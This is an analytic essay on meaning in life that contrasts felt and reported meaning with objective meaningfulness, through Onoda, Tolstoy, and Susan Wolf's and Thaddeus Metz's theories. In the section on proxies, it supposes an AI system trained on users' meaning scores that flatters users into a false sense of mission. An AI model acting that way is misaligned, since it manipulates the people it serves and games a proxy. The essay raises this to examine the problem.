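# Objective components of meaning in life that self-reports miss

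## Feeling that life is meaningful and having a meaningful life

Many philosophers think that whether a life is meaningful depends at least partly on something besides how it feels to the person living it, such as the worth of what that person does. Psychologists study whether people experience their lives as meaningful, almost entirely by asking them. A philosopher and a psychologist can therefore judge the same life differently without either being wrong.

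### Two lives

The Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944. Early the next year he received an order to stay and fight. He obeyed it until March 1974, more than 28 years after Japan surrendered, when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Japanese soldier Onoda hid in jungle 29 years after WWII* (2014), he and three enlisted men found leaflets announcing the end of the war and took them for propaganda. They patched their uniforms, kept their rifles in working order and attacked islanders they believed were enemy guerrillas. About 30 inhabitants died in these skirmishes. Back in Tokyo, Onoda said he had been fortunate to devote his young and vigorous years to his duty.

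Onoda probably would not have scored low on a questionnaire about meaning while he was in the jungle. By his own account, he had a mission that organized every day and a country that he believed he was defending. But his post had defended nothing since the war ended in August 1945, and people had died because he held it. Much of the world thought the years were a waste, though crowds in Japan greeted him as a hero. Onoda himself wavered. In memoir passages quoted in InsideHook's *The Japanese Soldier Who Fought WWII for 30 Years Too Long* (2018), he recalls three decades of polishing his rifle and asks "For what?", adding that he seemed only to have "caused a lot of people a lot of trouble". But in 2007 he told The Japan Times, in *Hiroo Onoda*, that "some dreams are best not to wake up from". According to the memoir, he learned in 1974 that the war was over, and that was enough to make him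 doubt what his years on Lubang had been for, even though he had learned nothing new about how he felt during them.

The memoir's reliability is doubtful, however. Its ghostwriter, Tsuda Shin, later wrote a second book to correct it. In a passage translated for Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, he recalls that Onoda's explanations of what he knew about Japan's defeat were "full of contradictions". If Onoda did know that Japan had lost, he was not acting on a mistake, and his professed devotion to an ongoing mission is harder to believe. The deaths of the islanders count against those years whether or not he knew.

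Leo Tolstoy had the reverse problem. In *A Confession*, he writes that in middle age he had a wife he loved, good children, a large estate, excellent health and fame. He had also run schools for peasant children. But when he thought about his land or his son's education, he asked himself what it was for and could not answer. He concluded that life was meaningless and came close to suicide. The introduction to a later translation, Tolstoy's *Confession* (1983), dates the crisis to the fall of 1879, after he had published *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina*. He would have scored near the bottom of a questionnaire on meaning in life that autumn, but few readers of the novels would judge his life by that score.

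Tolstoy argued that death would destroy everything he made and everyone he loved, and that nothing could be worth doing unless some of this survived. His low score would therefore have reflected a philosophical conclusion as well as a feeling. Someone who rejects his argument can reject that conclusion and still believe what he wrote about his despair.

### Felt meaning, reported meaning and meaningfulness

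Three terms make both cases easier to discuss. *Felt meaning* is a person's experience of their own life as meaningful. *Reported meaning* is the answer or score they give when asked how meaningful their life is. *Meaningfulness* is how meaningful their life in fact is, according to whichever theory of meaning in life is correct.

The meaning people report can differ from the meaning they feel, even when nobody lies. The UK's Office for National Statistics regularly asks people how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile, along with other questions about well-being. It found slightly more favourable answers in a telephone survey than in an online one, and its statisticians believe the method of collection is the main reason, although they could not measure its influence separately. *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates*, by Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui, found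 the same tendency in the Global Flourishing Study, which covers 22 countries. A wish to present a rosier picture to a listener cannot be the whole explanation, because *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) found higher well-being scores by telephone than in face-to-face interviews. Different sorts of people may also respond to different kinds of survey, but the more natural reading is that part of the score depends on how the questions are asked.

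Onoda and Tolstoy illustrate how felt meaning and actual meaningfulness can differ, in opposite directions. Better interviewing would not resolve this difference. Even if Onoda had answered with perfect candour and the questionnaire had captured his experience exactly, his score would be an excellent measure of felt meaning but would not show whether he was wasting his life.

People can also report a judgment about their lives instead of a feeling. A charity worker who has grown bored and detached might rate her life as highly meaningful because she thinks her work does a great deal of good. If she is right, her rating is accurate about her life but not about how she experiences it. Another worker in the same position might give a low score based on her boredom. The scores alone would not show whether each worker had rated her life or her experience of it.

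### What meaningfulness is not

Tolstoy moved quickly from doubts about his own life to the claim that all life is meaningless. Philosophers now usually treat these as separate questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* presents the distinction as standard. The meaning *of* life concerns humanity or the cosmos as a whole, often in connection with God, whereas meaning *in* life concerns an individual. Someone can believe that the human species exists for no purpose but that a good doctor still leads a meaningful life.

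Some philosophers hold that a meaningful life requires God or an immortal soul. If they are right and neither exists, then no one's life is meaningful, whatever people feel. In a Gallup poll across 132 nations, an average of 91% of respondents said that their lives had a special purpose or meaning, and in that case all of them were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) reports that few philosophers in the analytic tradition, the dominant one in English-speaking universities, still hold this view. Even religious philosophers tend to grant that lives such as Einstein's or Nelson Mandela's would have some meaning without God.

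Meaningfulness also differs from happiness. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they like, could make a life happy, but very few philosophers think it would be likely to make one meaningful. A life can apparently gain meaning after death, as when the public came to admire Van Gogh's paintings, and a person can gain it through a sacrifice that leaves them worse off. A minority of philosophers nevertheless hold that meaning is only objective well-being, the parts of a good life other than feeling good.

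A meaningful life also differs from a morally upright one. Making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer seems to add meaning without being an exercise of virtue. Immorality might still destroy meaning, but that would be a fact about what meaning requires, and it doesn't follow from the definition of the word. The killings therefore show that Onoda did serious wrong, but it takes a further argument to conclude that his life lacked meaning.

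### What philosophers agree on, and where they divide

Most philosophers in the field think that meaning is good for its own sake and that one life, or one period of a life, can have more of it than another. They also largely agree on examples of what makes a life meaningful, which they sum up as "the good, the true, and the beautiful": moral achievement and loving relationships, inquiry and discovery, and creative work. Their example of a meaningless life is Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for eternity. They do not agree on what the meaningful examples have in common.

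Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, says that most philosophers take meaning to be both valuable for its own sake and distinct from every other such value, but argues that the two claims are hard to defend together. Part of the difficulty is how little meaning a life can have. In everyday thought the minimum is none, but some philosophers believe in *anti-meaning*, which lowers a life's meaning below what it would otherwise be. The leading candidates are gratuitous cruelty and destruction. For these philosophers, it matters whether Onoda's years on Lubang were merely futile or whether the deaths subtracted from whatever meaning the rest of his life had. A questionnaire whose lowest answer is "meaningless" cannot record that difference.

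The main theories divide over the part that a person's own attitudes play.

*Subjectivism* is the view that a life's meaning depends on the person's own attitudes, such as what they care about, what they choose or whether they reach their goals. On a simple version of this view, someone who cares deeply about collecting a big ball of string has a source of meaning as real as any other.

A *hybrid theory* of meaning requires both the right attitude and a worthy object, where *worth* is the value something has whether or not the person values it. On this theory, the string collector's enthusiasm yields no meaning, and neither does valuable work that the worker doesn't care about.

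On a *purely objective theory*, a person's attitudes are not part of what makes their life meaningful. They matter only through their effects. For example, people who like an activity are more likely to do it and keep doing it.

Hybrid and purely objective theories both include an *objective component*, a condition of meaningfulness other than the person's own attitudes or feelings. Subjectivism was the dominant view in the mid-twentieth century but lost that position in the century's last quarter, partly because of examples like the ball of string. Its remaining defenders often doubt that anything has worth apart from what people value, and anyone who relies on an objective component needs to answer that doubt.

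Even if subjectivism is true, though, people can be wrong when they feel that their lives are meaningful. Onoda wanted to defend Japan, not merely to feel that he was defending it. If meaning consists in reaching one's goals, he failed by his own standard for 29 years while feeling that he was succeeding.

### Meaning as an experience

Psychologists such as King and Hicks (2021) instead define meaning in life as an experience, a mental state. Their review of the field, *The Science of Meaning in Life*, leaves the meaning of life to philosophers and theologians. It quotes the psychologist Eric Klinger, who wrote in 1977 that "meaningfulness is something very subjective, a pervasive quality of a person's inner life". He reasoned that no one can infer how meaningful a person's life is from their objective circumstances alone.

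A hybrid theorist would accept that reason but reject the conclusion Klinger drew from it. If meaning requires both a worthy object and the right attitude, neither circumstances nor inner experience alone can settle whether a life is meaningful. The division of labour is also less clear than it looks, because most analytic philosophers work on meaning *in* life, the same phrase that psychologists use for the experience. The two literatures therefore often use the same name for different subjects.

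Researchers have good reasons to study felt meaning. People can report on it, and researchers can study those reports without a theory of what gives a life worth. They have broken felt meaning down into coherence (the sense that one's life makes sense), purpose, and significance (the sense that one's life matters). The reports also predict later outcomes. In one British survey of more than 7,000 older adults, those who felt that what they did was worthwhile went on to have better social connections, lower alcohol use and a lower risk of divorce over the next four years.

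Findings about the experience of meaning can be mistaken for findings about whether lives are meaningful. After reviewing survey averages, which mostly lie above the midpoint of the scale, King and Hicks conclude that "the average life is pretty meaningful". Under their definition, this means that the average person experiences life as fairly meaningful, which the surveys support. A reader who takes "meaningful" in the philosophers' sense will understand a much larger claim, which average scores are not enough to support.

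### Proxies, and the question about AI

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Optimizing a proxy means choosing the actions that raise it the most. This works well as long as those actions also raise the thing it stands for. A correlation in past data does not guarantee that they will, because the optimizer may find actions that were rare or absent in that data.

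If a government rewarded officials for raising the national score on the British "worthwhile" question, they might help lonely people find company or unemployed people find work, which would probably improve both the score and people's lives. They might also move the survey from the internet to the telephone. If the telephone affects only how people answer, this would raise reported meaning without changing felt meaning. Or they might persuade people that whatever they already do is very important. Felt meaning would then rise along with the score, though nobody would be doing anything more worthwhile than before.

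The same problem arises for an AI system trained to raise the scores people give when asked how meaningful their lives are. Such a system might help a user repair a friendship or take up serious work. It might instead flatter the user into a sense of mission, or tell a story that makes trivial activities seem very important, and training would favour these methods if they raised scores more quickly or reliably. The user could sincerely report a meaningful life in either case. The system might therefore leave people with lives that feel meaningful but are not, and anyone who looked only at the reports might be unable to tell.

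Whether meaningfulness has an objective component is a philosophical question that surveys cannot settle. Experiments on ordinary judgment can show whether non-philosophers also look for something besides feeling when they call a life meaningful, although a majority can be wrong. Research on the questionnaires concerns their *validity*, the degree to which a test measures what researchers use it to measure. A questionnaire may be a valid measure of felt meaning but not of meaningfulness. Laboratory studies can test whether felt meaning rises when nothing else important in a person's life has changed.

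Research on extremists, cult members and conspiracy believers can show whether a strong feeling of meaning occurs alongside serious harm or error outside the laboratory. A one-time survey cannot establish that the movement or belief produced the feeling. Accounts of chatbot users who came to believe in a great discovery or mission can establish that this happens in conversation with an AI system, but they don't reliably show how often. Tests of AI systems trained on people's approval come closest to the imagined case because they can show how a system actually raises its score.

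## Wolf's theory: fulfillment in something worthwhile

In *Good and Evil*, Taylor (1970) used Sisyphus, whose stone rolls back down each time he gets it to the top, to illustrate a meaningless existence. Taylor then imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and injected him with a substance that made him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this would turn a terrible life into a good one. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the chapter, he held that a pointless life full of interest is far better than a life of worthwhile tasks that bore the person doing them.

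In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), which contains two lectures she gave at Princeton in 2007, the American philosopher Susan Wolf asks whether the injection that makes Sisyphus enjoy his task also makes his life meaningful. The task was boring, difficult and futile, she points out, and the injection cures only the boredom. His efforts still achieve nothing, however much he enjoys them, so many people will feel that his life lacks something. The missing thing cannot be a feeling, because his life could not be better from the inside.

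Wolf's example of Sisyphus is easier to judge than a more ordinary one, such as the woman she mentions whose world revolves around her goldfish. People dislike passing judgment on a life that someone might really be living, especially if that person would disagree.

Wolf can think of only two ways the drug could make Sisyphus love rolling a stone. It might delude him into seeing something in the task that isn't there. Or it might dull his mind, so that he no longer notices how futile the task is or thinks of better things he could be doing. Either way, he would be worse off in one respect, even if a man who cannot escape his punishment is better off enjoying it.

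So far, readers who share Taylor's reaction to the example have no reason to change their minds. Some subjectivists also reject the description of the case. Parmer (2021), for instance, argues in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* that a life devoted to activities without objective value need not be futile.

### Love, worth and involvement

Wolf's theory is that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on it. She calls this the Fitting Fulfillment View, and it is probably the best-known hybrid theory.

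Wolf begins with actions that neither self-interest nor duty explains well. When she stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter, she would be better off asleep, and she has no moral duty to get the angle of the wings right. She does it for her daughter's sake. Wolf calls such motives *reasons of love*, and she thinks people can also have them towards philosophy, the cello or a garden. But people can love the wrong thing, as when a teenager signs over his trust fund to a cult. Wolf therefore thinks love gives a life meaning only under certain conditions.

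The person must care fairly deeply about something. Someone who is bored by or alienated from most of what they do does not meet this condition.

What they care about must also have worth. Wolf reaches this condition through the popular advice to become part of something larger than oneself. She takes the advice to mean that the value must have its source at least partly outside the person. "Larger" cannot refer to size, because Sisyphus's stone might be enormous. It also cannot mean "more valuable than oneself", because a person can find meaning in caring for a disabled partner, whose life is worth no more than their own.

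This independence has two sides. The first concerns who or what benefits. Eating fine chocolates is good only for the eater, whereas helping a neighbour is also good for someone else, and few people would dispute that difference. The second concerns the standard of judgment, since people can be wrong about whether a project is worthwhile. Most of the controversy about the theory concerns this second claim.

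A project's worth also has to be in some proportion to what a person puts into it. A goldfish's comfort and one more handwritten copy of *War and Peace* may well have some value, but neither seems valuable enough to justify devoting a whole life to it. Wolf says only that some such condition seems to operate in the background, and she doesn't say how to apply it.

The involvement has to be active, such as creating, protecting, promoting or honouring what one loves. Admiring it from a distance is not enough.

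Wolf's lectures left unclear how far a person must also succeed. When John Koethe raised this in his comment, Wolf replied that success matters but that people who fail have usually still achieved something. A scientist whose life's work came to nothing may still have trained students and contributed to a larger inquiry. Claus von Stauffenberg's plot to kill Hitler failed and led to hundreds of deaths, including his own. Wolf nevertheless agrees with another commentator, Robert Adams, that the plot gave Stauffenberg's life great meaning, partly because it showed the world that some Germans had resisted. Partridge (2020), in *Affinity, Worth, and Fecundity*, finds that Wolf's earlier essays also require some success. Their examples of failure include a scientist whose rival publishes first and a person who builds a life around a fraudulent lover.

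Finally, a person's fulfillment must come from the good that he does. Suppose Sisyphus's stone-rolling scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, and he neither knows nor cares. He is now both fulfilled and useful, but Wolf sees no more reason to call his life meaningful than before.

### Why fulfillment is more than pleasure

Wolf treats fulfillment as a good distinct from pleasure, opposed to boredom and alienation rather than to pain. A person can enjoy roller coasters, hot fudge sundaes and bargains on dresses and still feel that something is missing. Writing a book or nursing a sick friend can be fulfilling even when the person doing it is anxious and exhausted.

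She also thinks fulfillment has a cognitive component, because finding something fulfilling is partly a matter of seeing it as good apart from one's own enjoyment. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can be intensely pleasant, but hardly anyone would call it fulfilling. She therefore prefers the first explanation of the drugged Sisyphus, that he is deluded, since he has to see some value in rolling the stone to be fulfilled by it.

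If that is right, fulfillment can be mistaken, unlike the taste of a peach. Wolf imagines a young lawyer who sees his defence of an unscrupulous corporation as a noble act of justice, and a film star's assistant who thinks her employer's whims are of national importance. Both may feel fulfilled, but each sees value in the work that it does not have.

"Fulfillment" was an awkward word for the whole subjective side of Wolf's theory. Adams pointed out that someone who spoke to Stauffenberg on the evening his plot failed thought he looked "indescribably sad". In response, Wolf gave up the idea that one feeling accompanies every meaningful life, and she now speaks of a range of attitudes that includes love and fulfillment. She did not want to rely on love alone, because a housewife can love her family, or a conscript his country, and still feel trapped and empty. Other philosophers, including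 Partridge, doubt that meaning requires any such feeling.

According to Wolf, people care whether their fulfillment is fitting, even if it feels the same either way, because they want their lives to be worthwhile from some point of view besides their own. She compares this with the wish not to be alone, which merely feeling accompanied would not satisfy.

### What a sincere report can get wrong

Wolf gives the example of a cult member who believes that obeying her leader and increasing his power are worthwhile goals. If they are not, then on this theory she is mistaken when she says that her life is meaningful, even if she is sincere and describes her fulfillment accurately. As with Onoda, the error lies outside her experience, so a researcher would have to find out about the cult to detect it.

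On Wolf's theory, low self-report scores are more informative about meaning than high ones. The theory requires love, fulfillment or a similar attitude, so someone who accurately reports years of emptiness has lacked a necessary condition of meaning, however much good their work does. An accurate report of years of fulfillment shows only that this one condition is met.

Low scores can also mislead. Wolf uses the example of Tolstoy, who could not see the value of what he had done. He was wrong to dismiss his novels, which had already helped to make his life meaningful, but his despair may still have made the years in which he felt it less meaningful. Wolf also allows that people can feel alienated from everything during a slump and then recover without changing what they do. Answers collected over several years should therefore measure the subjective side of meaning better than one answer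 given on a bad day, but they would not measure worth any better.

Some people cannot tell whether their projects have succeeded. Koethe argues that this is normal for ambitious artists, because the kind of art they attempt has no clear criteria of success. One of his examples is Henry Darger, a reclusive janitor in Chicago who left an illustrated story of more than 15,000 pages. Koethe thinks there may be no fact about whether it fulfilled an artistic aim or merely expressed a psychological compulsion. Wolf accepts that an artist may have a meaningful life without being able to know it. If so, even the most honest and reflective respondents could not always report whether their lives are meaningful.

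### Who is to say what is worthwhile?

The obvious objection to Wolf's theory is that she never explains what objective attractiveness is. She agrees that she has no satisfactory account and calls it an unsolved problem. In *Fitting Fulfilment*, Hiekel (2018) finds only four claims about it in her work: worth does not depend on the individual, it is the source of the person's fulfillment, the person can recognize it, and the person can be wrong about it.

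Wolf explains why she rejects the easier accounts of worth. Worth cannot be whatever a community values, because if one person can be wrong about value, so can five thousand. A more promising account defines worthwhile things as those a rational, sensitive and well-informed judge would value. But if the judge's approval makes them valuable, it is hard to see why an imaginary person's approval should create value when real people's approval cannot. If the judge only detects existing value, the account leaves value unexplained.

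Hiekel proposes replacing objective attractiveness with *rational* attractiveness. On this view, a project gives life meaning if the person has a favourable attitude towards it and can justify that attitude with reasons that anyone could accept. This avoids any commitment to mysterious properties, but Wolf's question about the ideal judge seems to apply here too. Either people would accept the reasons because the project is worth doing, which leaves worth unexplained, or their acceptance is what makes it worth doing, and Hiekel has to explain why.

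The charge of elitism is that any list of worthwhile activities will reflect the tastes of whoever writes it. In another comment on the lectures, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote that Wolf's own examples, such as political causes, art and the preservation of natural beauty, presuppose the values of liberal, middle-class Americans. He described a shy student who loved riding. She had studied the history of horses, made most of her close friends through them and chosen her university for its riding team. Haidt feared that a theory of objective value might one day imply that all this was meaningless.

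Wolf's answer to "Who's to say?" is "No one in particular." Philosophers have no special authority, and people judge value better when they pool their experience and listen to those who know an activity well. She expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time has value. She also sees no harm in the student asking herself whether riding is worth so much of her life, since philosophers rightly ask the same about philosophy.

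This is a good answer to the charge of snobbery. Some projects can be worth more than others without anyone having the right to rank other people's lives, and Wolf says that ranking them is not her purpose. But the answer is less useful to a researcher who wants to measure worth, because if no group has reliable expertise, a panel of judges could record only its own opinion.

In a later exchange with the philosophers Arnold Burms and Cheshire Calhoun, Wolf discussed her claim in the lectures that even an imaginary, impartial observer could appreciate a worthwhile life. Burms asked whether an observer with no interests, temperament or character could distinguish meaningful lives from meaningless ones. In *Meaning in Life*, Wolf (2014) concedes that it is a good question whether anything would have value from such a standpoint, and says that people who hope their lives are worthwhile are not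 necessarily hoping for that sort of objectivity.

Burms suggested that people instead want recognition from particular others whose judgment is correct. Wolf finds this promising but does not think it fits everyone. Some artists and scientists care more about posterity than about any particular living person, and some environmentalists do not think the value of their work depends on what people would treasure. She therefore places worth somewhere between a view from nowhere and the opinions of specific people, without saying exactly where.

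Calhoun objected that people often love things for personal reasons. A person may love a song because it was playing when she met her husband. Wolf replied that they did not really disagree. She had used "reasons of love" to mean reasons for acting that come from love, such as a reason to help a friend move house, and not reasons for loving one thing rather than another. A person's reasons for loving something can be entirely her own, provided that the thing is worthy of love. She also does not need to be looking for meaning. Wolf assumes that most people simply act for the sake of what they love, and that their lives gain meaning as a result.

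### A crossword habit

Crossword puzzles illustrate how the conditions work together, partly because Wolf later changed how she treated them. In the lectures, she gives doing endless crosswords and smoking marijuana all day as examples of pastimes that do not make life meaningful. Two commentators then argued that she could explain such cases without the idea of worth. Haidt said that pursuits such as flagpole-sitting don't develop into the web of skills, friendships and knowledge that his student had built around horses. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly said that keeping a goldfish would not really fulfill any normal adult, but might fulfill a boy with an intellectual disability, because the fish would stretch his abilities and bring other people into his life.

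Wolf still held that fulfillment must come from something worthwhile, but she concluded from these cases that value can form around something that had none at the start. Throwing a ball through a hoop is not especially valuable, but people who care about basketball develop skills, form friendships and build traditions around it. She also mentions the documentary *Wordplay*, in which crosswords are a private daily ritual for some people and a competitive or creative pursuit for others. The film features Will Shortz, the crossword editor of the New York Times, who designed his own university degree in puzzles.

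A retired teacher who spends ten hours a day solving crosswords alone fails Wolf's condition of attraction if she does them only to kill time. If they absorb her but she regards them as nothing more than fun, she is enjoying herself but is not fulfilled. If she thinks they are worth doing, it still matters whether she is right. Her finished grids help nobody, but Wolf counts developing one's powers as worthwhile, at least for a runner or a pastry chef, and the teacher may be getting very good. Her solving probably has some worth, but it is doubtful whether it has enough for ten hours a day.

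Now suppose that she joins a club and begins to compose puzzles for other people. She is developing a harder skill, strangers enjoy her puzzles, and she teaches beginners. Her pastime is now much more worthwhile, and she is actively making it so. She also needs some success. If her clues are so faulty that nobody can solve them, her puzzles achieve little, although she may still have helped the beginners. Her fulfillment must also come from what is worthwhile. If the other members bore her and she comes only for the free puzzles, the friendships and the teaching add no more meaning to her life than scaring away vultures added to Sisyphus's.

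She might give her life the same high score for meaning before and after joining the club. Both scores could accurately reflect how fulfilled she was, yet on Wolf's theory her life would be more meaningful after she joined. The difference depends on facts about the puzzles, the other members and her relation to them, which a rating of how meaningful her life feels does not measure.

### Contentment without a belief in worth

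Burms, in *Fulfillment and Fitting Fulfillment* (2016), accepts that meaning involves an objective standard but doubts that radically subjective fulfillment is possible. As Wolf reports his argument, she had conflated two kinds of people. A contented marijuana smoker neither believes nor cares that his days have any value beyond his enjoyment, so "fulfilled" hardly seems the right word for him. He might say that he is happy but not fulfilled. A woman whose lover deceives her, or a teenager taken in by a cult leader, cares about value but is mistaken about where it lies. Such people may well find their lives fulfilling, but only until they learn the truth.

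Wolf accepts the distinction but adds that it is blurry, because people are often unclear about what they value and why they enjoy things. She wanted to address people who care whether their lives are meaningful, and she admits that she would not know how to change the smoker's mind.

This concession weakens the argument from the fulfilled Sisyphus. If he loves the stone without thinking that rolling it is worthwhile, he is not fulfilled in Wolf's sense, so his case cannot show that fulfillment is insufficient for meaning. If he does think it worthwhile, he is mistaken, like the deceived lover. The deceived lover is the better example because her fulfillment is misplaced by her own standard. If she learned the truth, she would say that the relationship had not been what she thought it was.

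The distinction also matters for interpreting a high score. The smoker and the lover might both agree that their lives are meaningful, he because he is content and she because she believes she has found something of value. Learning that she had been deceived would probably change her answer, but no comparable discovery would change his, because his answer did not rest on a belief about worth. Onoda, if he sincerely believed that the war was still going on, was in the same position as the lover.

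### Good company in a bad cause

Once worth can grow up around an activity, it can apparently grow up around a harmful one. Serio (2020), in *If Goldfish Give Us Meaning in Life, What's Next?*, argues that Wolf's replies to Arpaly and Haidt changed her theory in a way that lets in cases she would want to exclude. On Serio's reading, the object of a person's love no longer has to be valuable in itself. What counts is a total:

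value of the object + value of the skills, friendships and other goods around it

A goldfish adds almost nothing to this total, but the boy's pride and his new friendships make it positive. Serio then imagines Nazis who hold a bake sale to pay for their annual night of vandalism. Their cause has negative value, but they work together and form friendships. If the value of that cooperation and friendship were large enough, the total would be positive and the bake sale would add meaning to their lives.

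One response is to deny that values simply add up. Gravy improves chips but ruins ice cream, so its contribution depends on what it is served with. Similarly, friendship might make a Nazi group worse, perhaps by making it more effective. Serio grants that this would deal with the bake sale but thinks it would leave milder cases unsettled. In one, a farmer spends his life slaughtering cattle, which Serio assumes for the sake of argument to be a harm, but he also feeds his family, gives meat to people in need and earns his community's respect. Another is the painter Paul Gauguin, who made great art but abandoned his family to do it. Serio argues that a defender of the theory could reach either verdict about each man from the same facts, and that an appeal to anti-meaning would not settle the farmer's case.

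The bake sale is the weaker objection. Wolf describes value forming around an interest that is "initially neutral in itself", which fits a ball game but not a campaign of vandalism. She also says that nobody can get meaning from projects of wholly negative value, such as child abuse. She never says that enough friendship could outweigh a vicious aim.

The farmer is harder for Wolf, because his work is not wholly bad. Her theory allows two possible verdicts on his life, depending on how much each value counts, and she does not say how much each does. Serio treats this as a contradiction, but it makes the theory incomplete rather than inconsistent. Wolf could reply that many lives have no exact degree of meaning and that she never set out to rank them. But Serio wants a theory that can guide people's choices, and Wolf's does not settle whether the farmer should give up slaughtering for the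 sake of a more meaningful life.

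## Metz's theory: reason directed at what is fundamental in human life

Wolf's theory requires a worthy object but does not explain what makes an object worthy. Thaddeus Metz, then a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, tried to explain this. He owed his interest in the subject to Wolf. According to Meseroll's (2016) review of his book on meaning, he heard her give a talk in 1997, when he was a graduate student.

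Metz (2011), in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, asked what the lives of people such as Nelson Mandela, Albert Einstein and Pablo Picasso have in common that makes them highly meaningful. He set aside answers that appeal to God or to good results in the long run. He argued that people are surer that rescuing thousands of children from the Warsaw Ghetto gives a life great meaning than that God exists or that the rescue will turn out well over the centuries. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can be sure of something before they have evidence for what underlies it, as they were sure that rain was water long before they had any evidence that water was H2O.

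He then looked for counterexamples to the remaining theories. If great meaning came from absorption in something other than oneself, a soap opera could provide it. If it came from close attention to something real, staring at a navel could provide it too. Richard Taylor once thought that a Sisyphus in love with his stone led a good life, but later decided that a meaningful life is a creative one. This leaves out people who nurse the sick in unoriginal ways. Approval from an impartial standpoint is not enough either, since everyone might approve of helping people get their toenails trimmed.

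Metz concluded that a life gains great meaning when a person directs reason, positively and substantially, at the fundamental conditions of human existence. These are the conditions largely responsible for many other conditions of human life. Directing reason at them positively can mean producing, protecting, revealing or respecting them.

### What makes a condition fundamental

A condition can be responsible for others by causing them or by explaining them, and Metz does not choose between the two because they usually go together. In *Fundamental conditions of human existence as the ground of life's meaning* (2014), he compares a company's chief executive with its janitor. The company needs both, but only the chief executive's decisions determine much of what everyone else does. So a condition can be necessary without being fundamental. For example, human life depends on no asteroid having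 wiped it out, but that explains very little about how people live.

Metz's moral example is Mandela, who spent more than 30 years fighting apartheid. Apartheid stunted black South Africans' ability to make choices in light of their community's values, and such choices explain much of the course of people's lives. If Mandela had trimmed their toenails instead, he would have changed little else in their lives. Einstein discovered how space and time work, which explains a great deal about the world people live in, whereas the number of redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, explains almost nothing. Picasso's *Guernica* is about war, and nobody could understand much of human history without understanding war. A novel about dust would have an equally universal subject, but dust explains little else in human experience.

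The use of reason must also be substantial. An heir who writes a cheque to Oxfam may help people to run their own lives, but the gift takes no hard work, planning or devotion. An amateur who has memorized E = mc² lacks a physicist's understanding of what it explains.

Fundamental conditions need not be good. *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* (Metz, 2015) gives the examples of xenophobia and war. Social scientists and novelists can gain meaning by revealing these conditions. This makes it harder to define a positive response, since a general who starts a war also shapes human history. Metz can exclude the general because war destroys people's ability to choose, but that implies some fundamental conditions matter more than others, and the definition of "fundamental" does not determine which.

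### The clauses added in 2013

The 2011 paper covered only great lives. In *Meaning in Life: An Analytic Study*, Metz (2013) turned the paper's principle into a theory of how much meaning any life has. In a review of the book, Goetz (2014) quotes the full statement of the theory, which adds several clauses to the basic idea.

People can gain meaning by opposing threats to fundamental conditions as well as by supporting those conditions. The example of a person who hates injustice motivates this clause. Her strongest attitude is hostile, but it seems to add meaning to her life, and fighting the injustice would add more.

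The theory also includes moral constraints. Suppose a doctor kills a patient who has only a cold and uses his organs to save five other people. Under the basic statement of the theory, the doctor would gain a good deal of meaning, because he used skill and planning to protect five people's ability to lead their lives. Metz thinks that he gains little or none, because he degraded the patient by using him as a means. Meseroll sees a tension here, since Metz also says that meaning is distinct from morality. But one value can depend on another that is distinct from it, just as a verdict can lose its authority because the trial was unfair, even though a fair trial and a correct verdict are different things.

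Under another clause, a life has more meaning if its worse parts cause better parts towards its end, in a way that makes a compelling and ideally original story. Suppose two people each spend ten years in prison and then ten years campaigning for prisoners' rights. One campaigns because of what he saw inside, while the other would have done so anyway. The first man's life has more meaning because his years in prison led to his campaigning. Metz (2014) adds in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value* that this is no reason to bring about something bad for the sake of a better story.

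Metz also considers repetition a defect in a life's story, even if the person is not bored. He thinks it is part of what is wrong with the life of Sisyphus or of a worker on an assembly line. The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein objected with the example of a doctor who happily cures malaria all her life, and asked whether her life would have been more meaningful if she had also cured some yellow fever. Metz is inclined to think it would. His view is more plausible for a doctor who learns from her cases and finds cheaper treatments, but she also does more good, so the example does not show that variety itself adds meaning.

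The last clause allows for anti-meaning. Blowing up the Sphinx for fun subtracts meaning from a person's life, whereas oversleeping only fails to add any. According to Goetz, Metz's other examples include spreading nuclear waste, torturing people for fun and holding racist beliefs. Racist beliefs are notable because people can hold them without acting on them or recognizing them as racist.

### Attraction without a requirement

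Metz counts desires and emotions as part of reason when they respond to judgment, as when someone stops wanting to smoke after deciding that it is harmful. On his view, a person who loves worthwhile work therefore directs more of her rational nature at it than someone who does the same work without feeling, and her life has more meaning. But decisions and effort can be enough to give a life meaning without love or enjoyment. Meseroll doubts that enjoyment adds anything, and suggests that it may affect only how meaningful a life is *for* the person living it, not how meaningful it is.

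Wolf, by contrast, requires love, fulfillment or a similar attitude. Metz would agree with her that Sisyphus gains no meaning from unknowingly scaring off vultures, because people must at least foresee the good they do. But suppose Sisyphus learns about the vultures and, out of duty alone, carefully plans his route to keep them away, hating every minute. On Metz's theory his life has gained some meaning, but on Wolf's it still lacks a necessary condition for meaning.

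This makes Metz's view hard to classify. It is not a hybrid theory like Wolf's, because it does not require a feeling of attraction, but it is not purely objective, because what a person intends, chooses and loves is part of what makes their life meaningful.

Metz denies that attraction is necessary, and one of his two other objections to Wolf is that people can find meaning in negative attitudes towards injustice, sickness and poverty, such as hatred of poverty, which is not a kind of attraction. Wolf could reply that a person who hates injustice usually loves justice or the people who suffer from its absence, and she already counts Stauffenberg's plot against Hitler as meaningful. The objection is therefore more of a problem for her slogan than for her theory, unless hatred of a wrong motivates some people who feel no corresponding love.

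His other objection is that "objective attractiveness" is much too vague without a further theory, as Wolf has admitted. But her theory can be completed without being abandoned. A hybrid theorist could use Metz's account of fundamental conditions to say which objects are worthy, and still insist that the person must love them.

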